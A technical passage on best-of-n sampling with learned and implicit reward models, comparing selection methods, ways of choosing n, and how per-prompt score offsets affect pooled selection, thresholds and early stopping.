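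They also prove a matching lower bound. Any method that scores independent completions from the reference model will, in some cases, do no better than this trade-off, apart from the logarithmic factor. The bound doesn't apply to methods whose draws depend on earlier ones. For example, Yu and colleagues feed high-scoring completions back into the prompt before drawing the next one, and prove that this beats best-of-n under a particular model of how language models are trained.

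These bounds describe the worst case and are too loose for choosing $n$. With a pairwise error of 0.15, which would be good for a real scorer, the first term already exceeds 1 at $n=4$ if we ignore the constant. The bound is then uninformative, because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1.

Of the two assumptions, the one about squared error suits a learned reward less well, because preference training doesn't fix the level of the scores and best-of-n doesn't use their level or scale. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the selected completion. Adding the same offset to every score for a prompt has the same effect. In the four-completion example, the implicit rewards rank the completions perfectly, but each is 1.590 below the true reward, so their squared error is 2.53. One could first choose the offset and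 scale that fit best, but the assumption would still require the gaps between scores to be accurate, which best-of-n doesn't need.

A small squared error doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. If most completions have almost the same true reward, tiny errors can change their order. Sriraman and Block construct a case where the squared error approaches zero while the pairwise error stays above a fixed value.

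But a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high expected reward, because it doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Suppose the invented source is a fabricated drug dosage with a true quality of −100 instead of 0. The order of the completions is the same, so the pairwise error is still about 2%, and best-of-4 still has a true win rate of 71% against a single draw. However, its average true quality falls from 1.79 to −2.15, and the best choice becomes $n=1$.

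For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-n with a tuned $n$ optimal. For ordinary chat, where poor answers are about equally bad, win rate is a reasonable target. When a few failures are far worse than the rest, a team should measure expected reward or count those failures separately.

### Softer ways to select

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which selects each completion with probability proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$. In the invented-source example, one possible pool of 64 contains one answer with an invented source, 25 good answers and 38 mediocre ones. Best-of-64 returns the answer with the invented source, which has quality 0. With $\beta=1$, soft best-of-n returns that answer only 7% of the time, and the average quality of its selections is 1.53.

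If the developers doubled every score without changing $\beta$, the chance of returning the invented source would rise to 20%, so soft best-of-n needs a calibrated scale. In tests by Aminian and colleagues, it reduced the decline caused by the weak reward model. Their theory suggests that ordinary best-of-n is better when the scorer makes no errors, because softening then only discards good information.

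*Best-of-Poisson*, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, uses only the order of the scores. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1 to guarantee at least one completion, and runs best-of-n with that many completions. The winner's quantile $u$ has density $(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy is very close to the optimal policy of KL-regularised training, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score.

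Best-of-Poisson can therefore stand in for training a separate policy at each strength of regularisation, and it takes less compute. It doesn't prevent over-optimisation, though. In the invented-source example, an average of 64 draws gives a true quality of 1.05, the same as best-of-64. In Khalaf's experiments, the true reward also fell when $\mu$ was too large.

Their remedy is *HedgeTune*, which chooses the setting from a sample of completions with both scores and true rewards. It converts each score to its quantile and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, this means solving

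$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the true reward at quantile $u$. The left-hand side is the derivative of the average true reward with respect to $n$. HedgeTune can tune $\mu$ in the same way, or $\beta$ in soft best-of-n. The conversion to quantiles also removes the need for a calibrated scale. With an implicit reward, a team must compute the quantiles separately for each prompt, because the missing offset makes scores from different prompts incomparable.

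In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 responses to one prompt with a scorer designed to be correct except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. From about $n=50$, tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. But they tuned only soft best-of-n, and a smaller $n$ would also have avoided much of best-of-n's loss in true reward.

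Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ completions and returning a random one from the top $n/M$. With $n=64$ and $M=8$, the choice is among the eight highest-scoring completions. In the example pool, these are the completion with the invented source and seven good answers, with an average quality of 1.75. However large $n$ is, the method can't make a completion more than about $M$ times as likely as it was in a single draw, so drawing more can't keep increasing the harm. As $n$ grows, the example's average quality approaches 1.84.

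This rule needs only the order, but someone still has to choose $M$, which now controls how strongly the system selects. The paper proves that the rule is as good as tuned best-of-n in the worst case but doesn't test it on a language model. Its authors expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common when a team doesn't need protection against a large $n$.

| Method | Settings to choose | What it needs from the scores |
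|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n$ | Order |
| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu$ | Order |
| Random choice from the top $n/M$ | $n$, $M$ | Order |
| Soft best-of-n on quantiles | $n$, $\beta$ | Order |
| Soft best-of-n on raw scores | $n$, $\beta$ | Gaps on a calibrated scale |
| $\chi^2$-regularised selection | $n$, penalty strength | Gaps on a calibrated scale |

None of these methods needs the partition function, and all of them have a setting that depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed.

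### Whether and where quality turns down

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study those errors by asking how good completions are at each score quantile. Let $m(u)$ be the average true quality of completions at quantile $u$. The average quality of best-of-n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 m(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

An extra draw changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best, so its value depends mostly on how $m(u)$ changes near $u=n/(n+1)$. Going from 9 draws to 10 depends on completions around the 90th percentile, and going from 99 to 100 depends on those around the 99th. If $m(u)$ never falls, quality never falls as $n$ grows. If $m(u)$ falls near the top, the percentile where it starts to fall indicates the $n$ at which quality starts to drop.

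Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that $V(n)$ can't have more turns than $m(u)$. Khalaf and colleagues state that quality has at most one peak or trough as $n$ grows, whatever the true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that completions the scorer ranks between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1% are correct, and all others are wrong. The accuracy of best-of-n then rises to 47% at $n=6$, falls to 29% at $n=25$, and reaches 63% at $n=100$. A search that stops at the first peak is therefore reliable only if $m(u)$ has a single peak.

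Whether $m(u)$ turns down depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. The table shows how many times more likely a completion of quality 1 is to receive a given score than one of quality 0, when the score is the true quality plus an independent random error.

| Distribution of errors | Same score of 5 | Same score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 90 | more than $10^{21}$ |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 |
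| Student's $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.2 | 1.08 |

With Gaussian errors, a very high score is strong evidence of quality, so a larger $n$ keeps helping. With Laplace errors, the benefit levels off. The $t$ distribution produces extreme errors so often that a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and as $n$ grows, the quality of the chosen completion eventually falls back to that of a random draw. If half of all completions are correct and the errors follow this $t$ distribution, the best $n$ is 11.

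A more accurate scorer delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with slightly heavier tails, raising the correlation between score and true quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best $n$ from 12 to 32.

The errors can also depend on quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated Gaussian errors that grew with true quality, and at all six correlation levels the best result came at the largest $n$ they tried, 512. When the worst completions had the largest errors instead, quality eventually fell as $n$ grew at four of the six levels, and in the worst case best-of-512 did worse than a random draw. This happens because the highest scores come mainly from the completions whose scores vary most, which in this case are the bad ones. One scorer that failed in this way still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

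To see how often this happens with real reward models, the researchers used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. They tested 13 explicit reward models on five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations, they computed the *tail excess*, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus that of all 32. It was negative in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

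With three of those reward models, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, best-of-32 was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a random draw. Eurus-RM-7B was the only one that clearly helped at small $n$ and did harm at larger $n$. Best-of-$n$ accuracy with it peaked at $n=2$ and fell by 5.9 points by $n=32$. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The tail excess for Eurus-RM-7B was 13 points on programs from Llama 3 8B and −13 points on those from Claude 3 Haiku.

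The team then tested whether the tail excess could guide the choice of $n$. They split the prompts in half and computed the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they capped $n$ at the value that worked best on that half, and otherwise they kept $n=32$. On the other half, this rule raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six problem combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65 combinations. Soft best-of-n on quantiles, tuned on the same data, did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points.

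Ordinary pairwise accuracy identified the problem cases almost as well as the tail excess did, and the difference could be chance. All six problem combinations had pairwise accuracies below 54%, so a basic check would have flagged them. The spread of the highest scores predicted these cases poorly, so a team without labels can't expect to find a safe $n$ from it.

The input format can also matter. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when given both the problem and the answer. When the researchers gave one of them, Tulu-3 8B, only the answer, formatted as the user's message, accuracy peaked at $n=4$ and then fell by 6 points. When they kept the usual chat format and replaced the problem with a placeholder, accuracy did not clearly decline. The unfamiliar format was probably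 an important cause of the drop, so a team should check its template before attributing a decline to the scorer.

### Choosing n on a labelled set

A team can estimate $V(n)$ for every $n$ up to a limit $K$ from one pool of $K$ completions per prompt. The procedure uses only the order of completions within each prompt, so it works for both explicit and implicit rewards.

1. Choose the largest $n$ that the service can afford and call it $K$. Decide how to measure quality, giving serious failures their own weight if they cost much more than ordinary ones.
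2. Set up the prompts, generator and blind labelling as in the earlier test of pairwise accuracy, keeping different tasks separate. Draw $K$ completions of each prompt and rank them by score.
3. Label every completion if an automatic check exists. If people must do the labelling, they can label a sample. With $K=32$, they could label the top four and one random completion from each quarter of the remaining 28. For 200 prompts, this takes 1,600 labels instead of 6,400.
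4. Average the labels at each rank over all prompts, using one average for every rank within a sampled group. With rank 1 as the lowest score and $\bar q_j$ as the average quality at rank $j$, compute

$$\hat V(n)=\sum_{j=n}^{K}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\,\bar q_j.$$

5. Choose $n$ on half of the prompts and measure its gain over $n=1$ on the other half. When several values are within the margin of error of the best, take the smallest.

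The fraction in the formula is the probability that the highest-ranked of $n$ completions, drawn from the pool without replacement, has rank $j$. Suppose $K=4$ and the average qualities from the lowest rank to the highest are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The estimates for $n=1$ to 4 are 0.525, 0.617, 0.625 and 0.600. The highest estimate is at $n=3$, but $n=2$ is almost as good and needs a third fewer generations.

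If the difference in quality between two values of $n$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, 400 prompts give a 95% margin of about ±3 percentage points. Detecting a rare but serious failure may require a larger test. With 200 prompts and $K=32$, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 completions is more likely than not to be absent from the data.

The estimates also give no information about values of $n$ above $K$. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that for any quality curve up to $K$, another curve can nearly match it up to that point and later return to the level of a random draw. To raise the limit, a team has to label larger pools. It should also repeat the test after changing the generator, the scorer or the prompt format, since any of these changes can affect which completions score highest.

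## Decisions that need scores comparable across prompts

Best-of-n compares completions of a single prompt, so an offset shared by all of them can't change its choice. Other decisions compare a score with scores from other prompts or with a fixed number, and an offset can change these:

- *Pooled selection* keeps the highest-scored completions from a set that spans many prompts, for example to build a training set.
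- A *fixed acceptance threshold* keeps every completion that scores above one number.
- *Abstention* returns no answer when even the best completion scores too low.
- *Early stopping* draws completions in small batches and stops once one of them is good enough.

Ranking two models by their average score also requires scores that are comparable across prompts if the models answered different prompts. If they answered the same prompts, each prompt's offset adds the same amount to both averages and cancels.

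### How an offset changes the selection

Suppose that prompt P has completions with scores 5 and 4, prompt Q has completions with scores 2 and 1, and a team keeps the two with the highest scores. By raw score, it keeps both completions of P. If it first subtracts 4.5 from P's scores and 1 from Q's, they become 0.5 and −0.5 for P, and 1 and 0 for Q. The ranking within each prompt is unchanged, but the team now keeps the better completion of each prompt.

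Which selection is better depends on the completions' true quality. If people would rate P's completions 4 and 3 and Q's 2 and 1, selecting by raw score gives an average rating of 3.5, and selecting by adjusted score gives 3. If people would rate the completions 3 and 1 for both prompts, the adjusted scores give the higher average, 3 instead of 2. Pairwise accuracy is perfect in both cases, so it can't show which scores to use.

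### Measuring pooled selection

Mateusz Modrzejewski and Tomasz Radzikowski designed *Poolwise* to measure this difference. It takes a pool of completions from many prompts, with a score and an independent quality label for each completion. It keeps a fixed share of the pool by score and reports the average label of that share. It reports ranking accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has four responses to each of 378 prompts, and the test keeps 30% of the pool, or 454 responses. Random selection gives an average rating of 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves gives 3.73. Six explicit reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters select sets averaging between 3.20 and 3.33.

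The researchers then calculated how much of the remaining shortfall came from each kind of mistake. Choosing better how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing the rankings within prompts, could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added another 0.035 to 0.055. These figures overstate what any scorer could gain, because a single annotator rated each response and the calculation treats the ratings as exact. But they suggest that comparing responses across prompts was a much larger problem for these models than ranking the responses to one prompt.

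### Training with each prompt's average rating

A reward model trained on ratings instead of pairs does learn a level for its scores. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the model's reward for response $j$ minus its rating. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2,$$

where $\bar e$, $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ are the prompt's average error, reward and rating. An offset cancels in the sum on the right, which measures only errors in the gaps between responses. The final term penalises any difference between the average reward and the average rating, so it fixes the offset.

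Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the level matters. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on rated responses to 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, using three versions of the loss. The first used each prompt's correct average rating, the second replaced it with the average of another prompt chosen at random, and the third omitted the final term. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

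| Model size | Average rating used in training | Pairwise accuracy | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7B | From another prompt | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7B | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6B | From another prompt | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6B | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the model trained without average ratings had the highest pairwise accuracy but selected a worse set than the model trained with the correct averages. The difference at 1.7B is 0.118 points on a 4-point scale, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. Random selection from these prompts already gives 2.850, and training with the correct averages increased the gain over that baseline by about a third.

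Another experiment included ordinary Bradley–Terry training on preference pairs from the related HelpSteer2 dataset. When a 1.7B model trained this way chose the best of four responses to each prompt, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct ratings. Its choices were rated 0.016 points lower, a difference that could be chance. It did clearly worse when the two models selected 30% of the whole pool, where the gap was 0.180 points.

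### Subtracting the average score of reference completions

The researchers also changed the offsets of finished reward models. For each prompt, they generated twelve new responses, six with Qwen3-1.7B and six with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and subtracted the average score of these responses from every candidate's score. This *reference centring* leaves each prompt's ranking unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six reward models.

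| Reward model | Trained on | Share of the selected set replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

Each change equals the share of the set replaced times the average rating of the responses added minus that of the responses removed. For the first model, centring replaced half of the set. The added responses had an average rating of 2.65 and the removed ones 3.31, so the change is $0.5\times(2.65-3.31)$, or −0.33. In general, centring replaced responses to prompts that had good candidates with responses to prompts that had poor ones.

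Correcting for the sampling noise from estimating the reference average with only twelve responses hardly changed the result, so that noise isn't the main cause of the loss. Two Claude models that rated responses also selected worse sets after centring, by 0.098 and 0.215 points. In a test of whether responses followed checkable instructions, centring lowered the share that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered quality for five of the six reward models and made almost no difference for ArmoRM.

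Better selection may not produce a better trained model. *Poolwise* reports a preliminary experiment with two DPO policies, one trained on data selected by raw scores and the other on data selected by centred scores. Judges preferred neither policy, but each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model it started from, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

### Why an offset can be informative without being trained

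The three reward models trained on pairs lost at least as much from centring as most of those trained on ratings, even though the pairwise loss does not depend on the offset. Their offsets must therefore contain useful information that the loss did not train them to include.

The likely reason is that one network scores every prompt. Suppose it learns from pairs that each factual error should lower a score by 1. On an easy prompt, a completion with no errors scores 0 and one with a single error scores −1. On a hard prompt, a completion with three errors scores −3 and one with four scores −4. The training pairs only required a gap of 1 on each prompt, but the hard prompt's scores are 3 lower because the network applies the same rule to both.

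The loss would be just as low if the network also added 10 points to every answer about cooking. Nothing in the training data would correct this, so an offset can combine useful information with irrelevant features of the prompt. *Poolwise* contains evidence of both. Across HelpSteer prompts, the reward models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the offset therefore depended on judging the answer against its actual prompt.

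On single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, most reward models gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts, although people rated answers to longer and shorter prompts about equally. Results also varied more across repeated Bradley–Terry training runs than across runs with the correct average ratings. At 1.7B, the selected sets had average ratings from 2.97 to 3.11 across five Bradley–Terry runs and from 3.20 to 3.26 across five runs with ratings. This wider spread would be expected if the pairwise loss leaves the offset partly to chance, but the two versions also used different training settings.

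### What an implicit reward compares across prompts

In the ideal case, an implicit reward is the underlying reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which can be written as

$$\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The right-hand side is a *soft average* of the rewards of the reference model's completions. It lies between their mean and their maximum, moving from near the mean towards the maximum as $\beta$ decreases.

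The formula implies that an ideal implicit reward measures how much better a completion is than what the reference model would usually write for that prompt, not how good it is overall. In the earlier example, suppose that the reference model produces each of P's two completions half the time, and likewise for Q, and that $\beta=1$. The soft average is 4.62 for P and 1.62 for Q. The implicit rewards are then 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts, even though both of P's completions have higher rewards than either of Q's.

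The implicit reward can also reverse the order of completions from different prompts. If every completion of one prompt has a reward of 5, each has an implicit reward of 0. If 95% of another prompt's completions have a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 2, the better ones have an implicit reward of 1.72. Pooled selection would keep these before the completions with a reward of 5. That suits a team looking for examples that improve on the reference model, but not a team that wants the best answers overall.

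Reference centring resembles this subtraction because it also removes the typical score of a model's completions. The losses in *Poolwise* therefore suggest that implicit rewards would do worse than explicit ones at pooled selection. They don't show how much worse, because the experiments subtracted a plain average, used other models' completions, and started from explicit rewards.

None of the 21 scorers released in *Poolwise* uses a log-ratio. *Poolwise* computed implicit rewards only to check that its DPO training had worked, and their pairwise accuracy was 66% to 69%. How well implicit rewards select across prompts is therefore an open question.

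A real DPO policy may also lack the ideal offset. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both can drift up or down together, as in the earlier example with an unseen completion. If this drift differs between prompts, the scores don't reliably measure improvement over the reference model either. A team with a rated dataset can test whether the log-ratio or an explicit reward works better for its own model by running pooled selection with each and comparing the ratings of the two selected sets.

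### Thresholds and early stopping

A fixed threshold may not transfer to new prompts, even with an explicit reward model. For each of their six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in half of HelpSteer. On the other half, the thresholds kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, five of the six kept between 46% and 60%. Some of this increase may reflect better responses, but a team using one of these five thresholds to control dataset size would have kept far more responses than planned.

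Early stopping can avoid a fixed threshold if the goal is only to save computation. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each generation as opening a box that costs $c$ and contains a random reward $v$. For a known distribution of rewards, the best rule is to stop as soon as a reward reaches the threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

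$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,v-\tau)\big]=c.$$

At this threshold, the expected improvement from one more draw equals the penalty for drawing. If P's completions score 5 or 4 with equal probability and the penalty is 0.1 per draw, then $0.5\,(5-\tau)=0.1$ and $\tau$ is 4.8. For Q, $\tau$ is 1.8. In both cases the system draws until it finds the better completion. With a fixed threshold of 3, it would accept P's first draw even if that were the worse completion, and would never accept a completion for Q.

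Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts its threshold by the same amount, so it doesn't change when this rule stops sampling. The rule needs only the gaps between scores, measured on the same scale as the penalty for each draw.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues compute an optimistic estimate of $\tau$ from the scores seen so far and stop when the best score exceeds it. Because median rewards varied widely across 100 prompts, they measure each score against a high percentile of its own prompt's scores, normally the 99th. On two sets of prompts, the method reached the same average reward as best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations. The same reward model chose the completions and measured the result, so this doesn't show how people would rate the answers.

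A rule that stops sampling when it expects little improvement from another draw can't decide when to return no answer, because that decision needs a score with a meaningful zero point. If every completion of a prompt is equally bad, the expected improvement is zero, so the system stops early and returns a bad answer.

### An outside option in the preference data

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain a zero point by changing what labellers may answer. A labeller sees one or more completions and can either choose the best or reject them all. The model treats rejection as an *outside option* with a reward fixed at 0. With $J$ completions, the probability that the labeller chooses $y_i$ is

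$$P(y_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the outside option's term. Training raises the probability of the choices that labellers actually made.

For two completions with rewards of 1 and 0, the model predicts that labellers choose the first 58% of the time, choose the second 21% of the time and reject both 21% of the time. If both rewards were 2 higher, rejections would fall to 3.5%, but labellers would still choose the first completion 2.7 times as often as the second. Training can therefore learn the offset from the rejections, but not from comparisons between the two completions alone.

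A reward above 0 means that labellers would accept the completion more often than reject it. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts. Labellers may reject a factual answer for one small error and accept a poem with several flaws. Zero is therefore a suitable threshold for deciding whether to answer, but two completions with equal rewards may still differ in quality.

The method also depends on leaving the share of rejections in the training data unchanged. Suppose labellers reject 20% of the pairs they see, and a team resamples the data so that rejections make up 50%. By Rho and Lee's formula, every learned reward would be about 1.39 too low. The rankings would stay the same, but many acceptable completions would score below zero.

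Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark that neither response was valid, but those examples were removed before training.

### Sampling in small batches until an answer is acceptable

Rho and Lee use the zero point in a sampling loop, which divides a total budget of $N$ completions into batches of $n$:

1. Draw $n$ completions and add them to those already drawn for the prompt.
2. Find the highest-scoring completion so far.
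3. Return it if its score is above the threshold. Otherwise draw another batch.
4. If the budget runs out, return either the best completion or no answer.

The system uses a threshold of 0 throughout to save time, but avoiding bad answers requires a threshold that rises with the number of draws, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated completion.

The stricter thresholds come from hard prompts, which Rho and Lee identify by drawing 150 completions and testing whether fewer than 5% score above 0. Let $F(s)$ be the share of completions of these prompts that score at most $s$. The threshold for $N$ draws, $\tau_N$, satisfies

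$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0),$$

so the best of $N$ draws passes $\tau_N$ as often as a single draw passes 0. In their experiment, $\tau_N$ rose from 0.260 for 4 draws to 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

This formula controls the error of a single check, but a loop runs several. If the loop checks after 16 draws and again after 32, the chance that a hard prompt passes at least one check is about 1.5 times the intended rate when that rate is small.

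In the experiment, a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model continued movie reviews. A sentiment classifier defined true quality, with positive text counting as acceptable. The table compares ordinary best-of-32, which accepts the chosen completion if its score is above 0, with two batches of 16.

| Method | Acceptable and accepted | Unacceptable but accepted | Acceptable but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
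| Best-of-32 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches, rising thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 548 |
| Two batches, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 73 |

With the rising thresholds, the system accepted 70% fewer unacceptable completions. But it rejected an additional 474 acceptable ones, about three for each bad answer avoided, and the share of acceptable completions it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. This may be a good trade if a person can take over the rejected requests, but a poor one if the user gets no answer. With a threshold of 0, the loop accepted about as many bad answers as best-of-32 but averaged 6.16 seconds instead of 7.98.

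These results come from an easy setting. The simulated labellers followed exactly the choice model the scorer assumes, and positive sentiment is much easier to judge than helpfulness. The counts for each method also add up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts. Rho and Lee didn't test whether applying a stricter threshold once, after 32 draws, would have worked as well as the loop.

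### Training on ratings instead

Ratings give more information than an outside option because they measure how good a completion is, not just whether it is acceptable. But they take more work to collect, and raters must apply the same standard to different prompts. Differences between prompts account for 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and almost none of it in HelpSteer2. The cause is unclear because the datasets used different responses, raters and procedures. Whatever the cause, a reward model can learn only the differences between prompts that its ratings contain.

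A cheaper option is to add coarse quality labels to ordinary preference pairs. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. It predicts a preference from the probability that the chosen completion's rating is higher than the rejected one's. Even with a fixed scale, preferences alone don't determine how high the ratings should be, because giving probability 1 to ratings of 2 and 1 predicts the same preference as giving probability 1 to ratings of 5 and 4.

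The researchers therefore label some completions good, normal or bad, and train the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. Pairs without these labels can still be used for training. Across four model sizes, the labels raised average accuracy on three preference benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Such benchmarks mostly test whether a model scores the right response to a prompt higher than the alternatives, so these gains are not evidence that its scores are comparable across prompts.

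A log-ratio can't be used directly as a score whose zero is set by an outside option or a rating scale. For any trained policy, the average implicit reward over the reference model's completions is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is never above zero, even on an easy prompt where every reference completion is acceptable. To align the zero points, a team would have to train an additional output that predicts each prompt's offset.

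### Estimating the partition function from samples

Another apparent remedy, adding an estimate of $\beta\log Z(x)$ back to the implicit reward, requires a separate reward $r$ to estimate $Z(x)$. The implicit reward can't replace $r$ because its own partition function is always 1, so the estimated offset would be zero for every prompt.

Given an explicit reward, a team can average $e^{r/\beta}$ over $m$ completions from the reference model, but when $\beta$ is small, a few high rewards dominate this average, as in the four-completion example. Suppose the rewards of a prompt's completions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The relative standard error of the estimate is then

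$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{1/\beta^2}-1}{m}}.$$

| $\beta$ | Completions needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 5,360 |
| 0.25 | 890 million |
| 0.1 | about $10^{45}$ |

With $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 5 above the mean reward, but an estimate from 100 completions would typically be only about 2 above the mean, because the sample almost never contains the very high rewards that determine the sum. An error that was the same for every prompt would cancel when prompts are compared, but the highest of 100 rewards varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.43, and this random error doesn't cancel. The plain average that reference centring uses would have an error of only 0.1 with the same 100 completions.

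Real rewards have an upper limit, so the largest numbers in the table exaggerate the problem. But even when the estimate of $Z(x)$ is accurate, a team that has an explicit reward with a trustworthy level doesn't need it, because the team can use that reward directly to compare completions across prompts.

Rating a completion takes less work as a way to find a prompt's offset. In the ideal case, the offset is the completion's true reward minus its implicit reward. If someone rates P's better completion 5 and its implicit reward is 0.38, the offset is 4.62. P's other completion has an implicit reward of $-0.62$, so its reward is $-0.62+4.62=4$. This calculation has no exponential average, so a small $\beta$ doesn't make it noisy. With a real policy, the scorer's errors affect the offset, but averaging over several rated completions reduces them. The ratings must also be in the same units as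 the reward, and every prompt needs at least one rating, which is possible for a fixed dataset but not for new questions from users.
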